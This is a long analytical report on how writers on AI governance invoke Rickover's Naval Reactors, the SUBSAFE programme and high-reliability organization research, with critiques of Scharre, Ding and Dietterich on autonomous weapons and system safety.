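# How AI governance writing invokes Rickover, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE

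## Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and high-reliability organizations

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from design to disposal. SUBSAFE is the Navy's submarine safety certification programme, set up in 1963 after the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone on board. Both have a reputation for keeping dangerous machinery safe over decades. Think-tank researchers, academics, AI companies and witnesses before legislators have held up one or the other as a model for handling artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could do great harm. A smaller group of writers has drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. To judge these comparisons, readers need to know how the two programmes work and what social scientists have concluded about similar organizations. It also helps to know that in 2003 the investigators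 of the space shuttle Columbia's loss urged NASA, the US space agency, to learn from the submarine Navy.

### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He had developed his way of working before then. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* describes how, before and during the Second World War, he recruited young graduates into the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, had them write specifications ahead of industry practice, and bullied manufacturers into meeting them. In 1946 the Navy sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites of the wartime atomic bomb project, where he became convinced that the first nuclear ship should be a submarine.

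The Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, doubted that such a submarine was feasible and wanted its own scientists to study reactor concepts before the Navy took them up. Rickover regarded the reactor as an engineering job for industry. He drafted a letter threatening that the Navy would contract with manufacturers on its own, and within 48 hours he collected letters of support from the Secretaries of the Navy and of Defense. The commission gave way. He then secured a post in both the commission and the Bureau of Ships, so that when one refused him something he could say the other had made it a priority. In Yang's account, the double post began as a bureaucratic manoeuvre. Bowman, who held Rickover's old job in 2003, gave Congress a different reason that year in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*. He said that the Navy designed and operated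 the ships while the commission did the nuclear research, so Rickover needed authority in both to be responsible for a propulsion plant over its whole life. The two explanations are compatible, but only Bowman's connects the double post to safety.

When Rickover retired in 1982, President Ronald Reagan formalized the arrangement in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the order, one person heads both the Navy unit and the unit in the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's role. The director may be a civilian or an officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director has direct access to the secretaries of both departments and serves an eight-year term, which the secretaries can end or extend only if they agree. Bowman said the long term and the director's four-star rank were meant to provide continuity and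 stature. Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984 and 1999, and under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), they remain in force until a new law changes them.

The director's authority covers research, design, procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refuelling and disposal, and the standards that protect workers and the public from radiation. The government office itself holds much of the engineering knowledge, which Bowman argued makes the government an informed and demanding customer of its contractors. The designs are conservative. The reactors regulate themselves, key systems have backup components, and the equipment has to keep working after the shock of battle.

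Rickover treated choosing people as part of the engineering. He interviewed every officer who entered the programme, and Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, recounts that he shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair to see how people behaved as they kept sliding forward. Williams, who heads the Energy Department agency that houses the civilian half of Naval Reactors, admires Rickover but concedes that much of the Navy and the defence industry despised him. The executive order gives the director only "assistance and concurrence" in selecting personnel, but Bowman testified that he still conducted the interviews and made the final decision. Training starts immediately. In Bowman's time, a new headquarters engineer took an indoctrination course of several months, spent two weeks at a working training reactor, six months on a graduate-level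 nuclear engineering course and three weeks at a shipyard, and then attended seminars for another half year. NASA (2003), which studied Naval Reactors with the Navy's help, reported that reactor crews train for more than a year before they qualify.

Headquarters is small for its job. In 2003 it had about 380 people, some 50 of whom reported directly to the director, including the resident representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. Rickover had pioneered posting officers to live where the contractors worked, and because they answered to him, he could learn of a problem without waiting for the contractor to report it. His offices also gave him a carbon copy of everything they typed, including drafts, and he read the copies at home each night. As an example of this supervision, Yang describes how Rickover held four people responsible when corrosion fouled some reactor valves: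 the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the project officer at the facility concerned.

Decisions go through formal correspondence, and every part of headquarters with a stake must record its agreement. When staff disagree, they present both sides to the director. According to Bowman, engineers first work out which solutions are technically acceptable and only then choose among them by cost and schedule; if they need more money or time, they ask for it. Naval Reactors has no conventional safety department. Bowman called safety "mainstreamed", meaning that each engineer is responsible for the safety of their own work. He kept only a small section of safety analysts to maintain the models, talk to outside regulators and check that the staff had not grown used to some hazard. He and his successors credit this system for a record that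 officially includes no reactor accidents.

Rickover distrusted attempts to copy a single feature of his programme. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, he told Congress that people kept expecting him to have some easy gimmick, and that each element of his programme depended on all the others. Bowman quoted the passage to Congress in 2003 and agreed with it. Hewlett and Duncan, historians at the Atomic Energy Commission with unrestricted access to Rickover's files, wrote *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962* (1974) partly to find out whether he had a "magic formula" that others could use. They noted that neither Rickover nor his staff had been able to define one. Rickover's view of his programme therefore gives no support to proposals that copy only one part of it, such as the eight-year term.

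### The loss of the Thresher and the SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963 the Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died, including 17 civilians. In 2003 the admiral in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the sinking, but warned that nobody knows the exact cause (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

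The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that testing would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those joints were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water, and salt spray short-circuited electrical components, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew could then surface only by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but the air system restricted the flow and contained moisture, and ice probably blocked its pipes.

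The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, issued the certification criterion that December and, after 37 changes, turned the requirements into a manual in 1974. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping the sea out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if water does come in, two purposes that closely follow the Thresher sequence. Sullivan stressed that SUBSAFE covers nothing else. Other safety programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor, and even mission success is a side benefit. For each ship, engineers mark on diagrams the structures, systems and components critical to the two purposes. The requirements apply to these items, which lie within what the Navy calls the certification boundary.

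A single pipe joint inside the boundary shows how certification works. The shipbuilder's contract contains the SUBSAFE requirements. The yard tracks the metal from the purchase order through inspection on arrival and storage to installation, so that the right alloy ends up in the right place. Workers make the joint, testers test it, and each records the result and signs for it. The Navy calls the weld form, the test form and the pressure-test record objective quality evidence, meaning recorded facts, based on measurement, observation or test, that show a part or job meets its requirement. Reviewers who did not do the work check these records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. The builder and the Navy's supervising office at the yard then each formally state that the work complies. Sullivan said that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks this evidence, even if the best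 people did it perfectly.

In a certification audit, auditors sample one submarine's records and inspect some of its installed equipment before it goes to sea. In a functional audit, they examine an organization, its procedures and its work in progress to judge whether it can produce work that the Navy could certify. Shipyards, contractors, the fleet and the programme's own headquarters all undergo functional audits. After a certification audit, the manager of the submarine's construction or overhaul assembles the documents against a checklist and presents them to a certifying official, who authorizes sea trials. The submarine undergoes another review after the trials before it may operate without restrictions. From then on, anyone who opens up a system inside the SUBSAFE boundary must state in writing what the work is and which standard applies, and sign for the result. The Navy also inspects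 critical parts for wear at set intervals.

SUBSAFE involves three separate groups at headquarters. Programme managers run the building and maintenance of submarines and answer for cost and schedule. Engineers with technical authority, which the Navy formally grants for a defined subject, set and enforce technical requirements. Only they may approve a departure from a requirement, and they must identify the risk when they do. A submarine safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and carries out the audits. The Navy made that office independent in 1985, during a period in which its own reviewers found complacency in the programme. At the certification meeting, the programme manager presents the case with the other two groups present, and any of the three can stop the process until the issue is resolved. A senior official on the submarine side of the organization gives the final signature;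 for a new submarine, this is the executive in charge of acquiring it. The independence in SUBSAFE thus amounts to a veto for the engineers and auditors, who do not run the submarine programme.

The Navy also teaches the people who work on submarines why it does all this. Every year they watch a film about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### Two programmes, often merged

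Writers often treat Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as one programme because both concern nuclear-powered submarines, both belong to the same Navy command, and SUBSAFE adopted some of Naval Reactors' ideas. Naval Reactors is an organization with its own staff, laboratories and training reactors, and it covers aircraft carriers as well as submarines. SUBSAFE is a certification process that several offices and many contractors share, and it does not cover the reactor. NASA studied both before and after the Columbia accident and described them as two of several domains of submarine safety.

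The two programmes also organize oversight differently. Naval Reactors concentrates authority in one technically qualified director and makes safety everyone's job, so much so that the NASA team judged a separate safety or quality office unnecessary there. SUBSAFE divides authority among offices with different interests and has a dedicated office to check compliance. Reformers can therefore cite SUBSAFE in support of an independent safety inspectorate, or Naval Reactors in support of a single powerful technical chief, but neither offers much support for the other arrangement. An author who credits "the nuclear Navy" with either one leaves it unclear which programme is the model.

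### High-reliability organizations and normal accidents

An academic dispute lies behind the naval examples, over whether organizations can run hazardous technology without disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written in the wake of Three Mile Island, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event sets off the next with too little time or slack for anyone to step in. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

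The high-reliability school began partly as a reply. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous, complex systems and had very few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a computer scientist's short account of the research, lists nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid among their subjects. They also studied air traffic control. On the carriers, the researchers watched flight operations on deck, so their findings concern a part of the Navy quite different from Rickover's office or the submarine yards, although later writers tend to treat all of it as a single success.

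In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five principles, which most later writers quote. High-reliability organizations are preoccupied with failure, so they study near misses and take a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They are reluctant to simplify, and have people of different backgrounds interpret the same event. They are sensitive to operations, so a few people always know the present state of the system in detail. They are committed to resilience, and practice improvising because some failures will be new. Weick and his colleagues called the last principle under-specification of structures, and later versions call it deference to expertise. Under this principle, decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt the work.

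The two naval programmes match this list only in part. Bowman's insistence on hearing dissent and asking what else could go wrong fits the first two principles well. SUBSAFE fits loose structure poorly, because it has a fixed boundary and named signatories, requires written permission for each departure, and relies on settling beforehand who may decide what. A text that cites high-reliability research and the submarine Navy together may therefore be drawing on two conflicting ideas, loose structure and authority settled in advance.

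Counting accidents is unlikely to settle the argument with Perrow, because his theory predicts that disasters are rare, so a long clean record is consistent with both sides. Diane Vaughan explained more specifically how a careful organization goes wrong in her work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. She called the process normalization of deviance. Engineers saw seals in the booster rockets behave in ways the design did not allow, nothing terrible followed, and they gradually came to accept the anomaly. According to a chapter in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the same thing happened with the foam that kept striking the shuttle during launch.

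### The Columbia board and NASA

One of those pieces of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to NASA's organization as much as to the foam. The board consulted scholars from both camps, among them Weick, Roberts and Vaughan, and found neither theory entirely adequate. It took from the high-reliability side a picture of the culture NASA ought to have, and from Perrow the warning that added layers of protection can themselves create failures. It then compared NASA with three organizations that had largely avoided accidents: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch.

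The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared specific practices at NASA with those of SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, while NASA's requirements were easier to set aside. Naval Reactors expects written, peer-reviewed recommendations, but NASA officials had come to circulate slides instead. More than 5,000 people in the naval nuclear programme had attended a seminar on the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training on its own disasters. The board emphasized most the question of who may waive a rule. It reasoned that programme managers have to care about cost and schedule, while the people who own the technical requirements care more about rigour, so the owners should have the power to grant exceptions. In the shuttle programme, the same managers controlled schedule, cost, safety, requirements and waivers. The board recommended an independent Technical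 Engineering Authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would be the only body able to grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

SUBSAFE supports that recommendation well, but Naval Reactors supports it less clearly than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board implied. By NASA's description, Naval Reactors has total responsibility for both the programme and its safety, so the director also answers for cost and schedule. The separation exists one level down, where a critical decision needs the agreement of the technical managers as well as the programme manager. The board also wrote that the director serves at least eight years, although the executive order lets the two secretaries cut the term short by agreement. The comparison is weak evidence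 that the practices caused the good records. The board offered a comparison group only for the Aerospace Corporation, where rockets had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, and the two sets of launches may have differed in other ways. For the Navy, it compared miles and reactor-years with the shuttle's much shorter time in orbit.

Congress took the comparison further at a hearing on 29 October 2003. The House Science Committee (2003) called Admirals Bowman and Sullivan, along with witnesses from the Aerospace Corporation and the chemical company DuPont, and asked them how to make a safety programme independent without relieving everyone else of responsibility for safety. Sullivan described offices that check one another, while Bowman described a workforce that should need no policing and declined to say what NASA ought to change. SpaceNews reported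 that the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, thought NASA's first ideas for reorganizing itself fell well short. So by 2003 the naval programmes were already a model for a civilian agency with a different technology, and it was already clear that deciding which features to copy would be difficult.

### Four tests for a comparison

Some writers on AI build a proposal on the naval example, and others mention Rickover in passing to support a conclusion they would have reached anyway. Four questions, devised for this report, help to tell these uses apart.

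1. Does the text name a specific practice, and not just a reputation?
2. Does it say how the practice produces safety?
3. Does it state a difference between the Navy and the AI case and draw a consequence from it?
4. Would its recommendation change if the naval facts were different?

A use is analytical if it gets three or four yes answers, mixed if it gets two, and rhetorical if it gets one or none. The label describes how the argument uses the comparison, not how good the proposal is or whether its claims about the Navy are correct.

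The question about specific practices catches the most common shortcut, which is to cite decades without a reactor accident without explaining what produced that record. Naming objective quality evidence or resident representatives is enough for a yes. To pass on mechanism, an author must also explain how a practice works, for instance that a signed test record lets a reviewer refuse approval without having to trust the builder's word. The question about differences requires more than saying that AI is unlike a submarine. SUBSAFE engineers can identify the parts that keep water out, and an author who doubts that anyone can identify the safety-critical parts of an AI model in the same way should say what follows for the proposal. For the last question, the reader imagines that SUBSAFE had let programme managers waive their own requirements and still had the same safety record. If the author's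 recommendation would stay the same, it does not depend on the Navy's example.

The Columbia board's own comparison is analytical, though not on every count. The board described specific practices in detail and explained why managers under schedule pressure should not have the power to waive rules. It handled differences poorly, acknowledging that the organizations varied in size, complexity and mission but adjusting nothing to account for this. The fourth question is harder to answer. Official reviewers had urged NASA to make its safety organization independent ever since the Challenger accident, so the general call for independence did not depend on the Navy's example. But the board expressly based its specific remedy, a technical body that owns the requirements and alone may waive them, on the practices of its three model organizations, and a different naval record on waivers would have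 weakened the case for it.

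## Submarine safety and autonomous weapons: Paul Scharre and Jeffrey Ding

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he doubted that armed forces could run weapons that choose their own targets as safely as the US Navy runs its submarines. Eight years later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepted that the submarine force has an excellent record but argued that research on organizations like it overlooks how militaries buy and build software. Neither holds up the submarine Navy as a model for AI, although Ding cites Scharre as someone who did.

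### Damage potential and normal accidents

Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. He set aside the legal and moral objections to autonomous weapons, assumed that they work lawfully under most conditions, and asked what happens when they fail.

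Scharre's central concept is damage potential, the amount of harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to notice the fault and intervene. He illustrates this with four imaginary radar-hunting weapons that have the same sensor and the same flaw, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

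The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator has already located, so it can do little harm beyond that spot. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can still hit only one wrong target, but it has many more chances to find one. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One must get approval before each strike, so its controller can stop it after the first mistake, but the other could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Every drone with the same software would also have the same flaw, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. Scharre therefore thinks an autonomous weapon can be the more dangerous choice even if it makes fewer errors than a person.

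Scharre uses Perrow's normal accident theory to argue that failures will happen. Better testing, software checks and training make them rarer, but nobody can test every combination of conditions that a complex system will meet. In war, an enemy will look for ways to hack or trick the weapon. Scharre also warns that small probabilities mislead people. A commander might accept a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces, but if it encountered them millions of times in a campaign, it could hit them hundreds of times.

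His main military example is the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, as it often had in training. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator trusted the computer's identification, and the Tornado's crew died. The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April another battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to readiness, but either did not know or forgot that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Army investigators never established why the missile hit the jet.

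People were involved in both accidents and did not prevent them, but Scharre argues that they limited the damage. Operators could stop the system once they saw that something was wrong, while a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. He compares the person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. In Perrow's terms, the person loosens the coupling between one failure and the next. Scharre recommends keeping people in that role wherever possible and argues that only a very strong military need could justify removing them.

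### Scharre on SUBSAFE

Scharre discusses high-reliability organizations only after making this case, as one possible response to normal accidents. He thinks armed forces as a whole do not qualify, but that some communities within them have very good records, and he gives the submarine force as his example. He describes SUBSAFE in a single sentence, as a continuous process applied to design, material, fabrication and testing. He then quotes the figures that Sullivan gave Congress in 2003. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and afterwards lost only the USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

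Scharre doubts that the SUBSAFE model would transfer to autonomous weapons because other parts of the US military, and other countries' submarine forces, do not necessarily share the particular traits of the US submarine community. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a far higher accident rate. SUBSAFE has also reduced the danger of operating submarines but not removed it. He concludes that it would be "effectively impossible" to apply the same standards to all autonomous weapons across several military communities and many countries.

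Scharre uses nuclear weapons as evidence of how militaries behave outside the submarine force. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer briefly convinced American officers that a Soviet attack was under way. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear weapons between two bases without its crew knowing, and the weapons then sat unsecured on the aircraft until the next day. Scharre sees little reason to expect militaries to do better with autonomous weapons if they cannot reliably keep track of their most destructive ones. Commanders may take less care with autonomous weapons because precise machines seem safe. Such weapons could also spread to governments with less interest in safety, such as North Korea's.

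This argument counts against a universal standard but does not rule out a smaller one. A single navy could still certify one type of autonomous weapon in the SUBSAFE manner, much as the US Navy began with its own submarines, but Scharre does not discuss that option. He also does not say which features of the submarine force produce its safety record, so readers cannot check his claim that other units lack them. The Soviet comparison suggests that operating submarines does not by itself make an organization careful. But the two countries also built different boats, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of organization from that of design.

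Elsewhere in the report, Scharre makes two points that suggest a different objection, though he does not connect them to SUBSAFE. NASA engineers reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but it had only about 500,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million, and Scharre considers the same method unworkable at that scale. He also explains that even the designers of a neural network, a program that learns from data instead of following written rules, may not understand how it works. SUBSAFE depends on a list of critical parts. If nobody can draw up such a list for a neural network, inspectors have nothing equivalent to certify, however disciplined the organization.

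### Aegis in *Army of None*

Scharre returned to the subject in his book *Army of None* (2018), whose third part, "Runaway Gun", opens with a chapter on failure. The book uses another naval example, Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that many US warships use for air defence. Aegis can search for and attack targets on its own, and the Arms Control Association's review of the book cites it as an example of such a weapon already in service.

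One reader wrote in online notes on *Army of None* that SUBSAFE influenced Aegis and that Aegis seems very well managed. The reader compared Aegis operators to programmers, because they write and test the "doctrines" that set out what the system may do automatically and so know in detail how it will behave. Aegis is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than SUBSAFE, since it is an automated weapon itself. If the reader summarized the book correctly, one part of the Navy also adopted ideas from another, a possibility that Scharre did not address in his 2016 conclusion.

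It is much less clear whether Scharre himself had become more hopeful about high-reliability organizations. The same reader presents the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability school as unresolved, and the praise of Aegis may be the reader's own. When Scharre introduced the book at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, his prepared talk mentioned neither SUBSAFE nor high-reliability organizations. He cited Aegis and the Patriot as examples of systems with automatic modes, which at least 30 countries use because attacks can come too fast for people to respond. He then warned of a "flash war", in which opposing machines would provoke each other faster than any person could follow, with no referee to stop them.

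Scharre still stressed human control in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Soldiers can work with vague guidance, such as permission to defend themselves without starting a war, but he was not sure that AI systems would grasp the consequences in the same way. He thought that adding a lot of autonomy to a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis would make it more brittle. In both the talk and the interview, he relied on people keeping control and did not suggest that a well-run organization could replace them.

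Aegis also has a disaster in its past. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Readers can still think well of Aegis if the Navy handled the system better afterwards. But Ding traces the shootdown to decisions that the Navy and its contractor made while designing Aegis.

### Ding on the making of military software

In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), Ding accepts that studies of the Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines show excellent safety records with complex technology. But he criticises the two dominant approaches to studying military accidents, normal accident theory and high-reliability research, for beginning their analysis when a system enters service. By then, procurement officials and contractors have made most of the choices that affect safety. Ding cites a study of military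 aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

The US military has usually bought software by the waterfall method. Officials write the requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Users see the system late, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this produces displays that confuse operators under stress. Developers also miss hazards because they don't understand how people will use the system. When testing does reveal a problem, it is often too late to change the design.

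Ding illustrates this with the Patriot's failure to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A timing error grew worse the longer the Patriot's computer ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because people understood the fault, and that a better Army safety culture would not have prevented it.

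He then examines three accidents that other writers have blamed on complexity or poor training, and one operation that went well. He wanted to test his theory on cases that seemed to favor rival theories.

**USS Vincennes.** Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without that display, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. He also recalled that the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page official investigation never mentioned RCA. Ding's case is plausible, but it depends partly on one participant's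 memory of a dispute more than 40 years earlier. By Jaffe's own account, RCA's managers had some valid objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew with information.

A rival explanation for the crew's mistake is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new tracking number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard about a plane that really was descending. Some accounts treat this as a freak coincidence of the kind Perrow's theory predicts. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the risk and made Aegis alert its operators when it changed a number.

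Ding attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a design process that went back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernize the software. The identification problem that contributed to the Tornado's loss was already well known, and Scharre had quoted a Pentagon task force that was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding's explanation is that Raytheon did not have users evaluate the system until it was nearly complete. He concedes that normal accident theory better explains the loss of the F/A-18, because overlapping radars had created false missile tracks that designers could hardly have predicted. He also argues that more experienced crews would have had little chance to overrule the computer, since the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

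Ding and Scharre count these incidents differently. Scharre's 2016 report gives two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements. Ding, citing *Army of None*, gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12. He includes an episode in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the radar. Nobody died, and the Patriot did not fire, so the difference appears to come from how each defines an incident.

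The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its navigation system used touch screens for steering and, in backup mode, let crew in different parts of the ship take over the controls. The designers had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in how people use machines. Crews surveyed by the Navy after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding acknowledges that the crew were exhausted and poorly trained, which fits the high-reliability account. The captain's conduct fits it less well. High-reliability researchers think experienced operators make a system safer when they can depart from procedure, but the captain regularly switched off safeguards by running the system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions.

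In August 2021 the US Air Force planned flights out of Kabul with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds programs in short cycles and revises them with users. The tool began to fail under the volume of flights, and the team repaired it within 12 hours with users' help. Ding presents this as evidence that frequent revision reduces the risk of accidents. He admits that it is one mission and that a mistake would have had less serious consequences than in the other cases. He adds that continuous revision without fixed requirements may not be the right method for nuclear command and control.

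The cases show that officials and contractors left known problems in place and that accident reports tended to blame the crew, but they don't establish Ding's broader claim that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely. Ding himself describes waterfall as the military's usual method, so many systems without serious accidents must also have come from it. A stronger test would compare accident rates for similar systems built in different ways.

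### Where SUBSAFE fits Ding's argument

Ding's criticism applies less to SUBSAFE than to the high-reliability research he discusses. The researchers in that field mostly observed crews at work, whereas SUBSAFE starts with the shipbuilder's contract and so covers the contractors whom Ding says other scholars ignore. He could have cited SUBSAFE as a military programme that deals with safety before a system enters service, but he mentions the submarine force only for its safety record.

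SUBSAFE would not have solved Ding's main problem, however. Its objective quality evidence shows that a part meets its requirement, but Ding's cases often concern requirements that were wrong or incomplete. Jaffe's supervisor said the Navy had never asked for the altitude display, so inspectors who compared Aegis with its specification would have had no reason to object. The Navy wrote the SUBSAFE requirements only after the loss of the Thresher, whereas Ding wants users to find such gaps during development. He also notes that a fixed sequence may suit hardware, whose failures are easier to predict than those of software, which is a reason to treat a submarine's pipes and an AI system differently.

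Ding is less careful with Scharre's position. He lists the 2016 report, along with Dietterich's essay, as proposing the high-reliability model for managing the risks of autonomous weapons. On the page Ding cites, Scharre calls transferring the model questionable and then "effectively impossible". Scharre did introduce high-reliability organizations as a potential response to accidents, but anyone who relied on Ding's citation would wrongly think he advocated the model.

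### The four tests applied

Scharre's 2016 report passes only the test that requires a relevant difference and a consequence. He argues that other forces lack the submarine community's characteristics and infers that its standards could not become universal. He names the areas SUBSAFE covers but none of its working practices, such as audits or the engineers' veto, and does not explain how it prevents accidents. His recommendation to keep a person in control depends on damage potential and normal accidents, so it would hold even if the naval facts were different. Neither his executive summary nor his conclusion mentions SUBSAFE. Passing only one test makes the use rhetorical under the scoring rule, although Scharre raises the example to examine an objection rather than to borrow the Navy's prestige.

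*Army of None* does better if the reader's notes are accurate. Having operators write and test their own doctrines is a specific practice, and it could prevent accidents because the operators know in detail how the system behaves. The notes don't show Scharre drawing a consequence from any difference between Aegis and newer AI. He also emphasises human control in public remarks, which suggests that his advice would be the same if the Navy had managed Aegis badly. Two yes answers make the use mixed, but the rating is provisional because it depends on someone else's summary.

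Ding also passes one test by distinguishing hardware from software and concluding that the military should involve users earlier when it buys AI systems. For the nuclear Navy, he mentions only experienced operators and a commitment to safety, which are closer to a reputation than a practice. He says high-reliability organizations let skilled operators bypass rules, but that practice cannot explain SUBSAFE's record, because SUBSAFE requires written approval for each departure. His proposed reforms would be the same if the submarine force had a poor record, because he bases them on the Patriot and two Navy surface ships. He uses the submarine force mainly to acknowledge the strength of a theory he wants to supplement.

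## High-reliability research in AI safety: from Dietterich to Arnold

Ding listed only Scharre and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as supporters of the high-reliability model for autonomous weapons. Dietterich had taken his military example from Scharre's *Army of None*, and other writers on AI safety borrowed from him. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger cited his essay in a report on the risk of human extinction from AI. Two years later Raymond Arnold, who helps run an online forum where people discuss AI risk, read up on high-reliability organizations after conversations with Critch and asked what AI companies could learn from them. All of these writers repeated the claim that some organizations run dangerous technology safely, but said very little about how the Navy does it. Arnold took his reference to Rickover from another source and did not find out how Rickover's programme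 worked.

### Dietterich's three lessons

Dietterich's essay discusses the Navy in only one short passage. Following Scharre, he reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, but he does not say what the crews did differently. He adds Scharre's suggestion that a force can deploy autonomous weapons safely only if it is a high-reliability organization. Scharre had argued in 2016 that armed forces as a whole are not high-reliability organizations, so anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to keep such weapons away from most units. Dietterich does not draw that conclusion, but he reaches a similar one about the police.

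He advises engineers to design people and AI systems together as a single high-reliability organization, and he looks for a technical counterpart to each of the five principles that Weick and his colleagues derived from human teams. An AI system should monitor its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models so that one model's mistake does not decide the outcome, much as careful organizations ask people of different backgrounds to interpret the same event. People must be able to understand its structure and predict what it will do. It should replan as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. It should also model its own expertise and its operators', so that it can send each problem to the right person.

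The analogy is weakest when applied to combining models. Two officers with different careers are likely to make different mistakes, but models that engineers train on similar data may well make the same ones. Scharre had raised much the same problem about drones that all run one program. Even so, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the high-reliability principles from later work by Weick, Sutcliffe and Roberts to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

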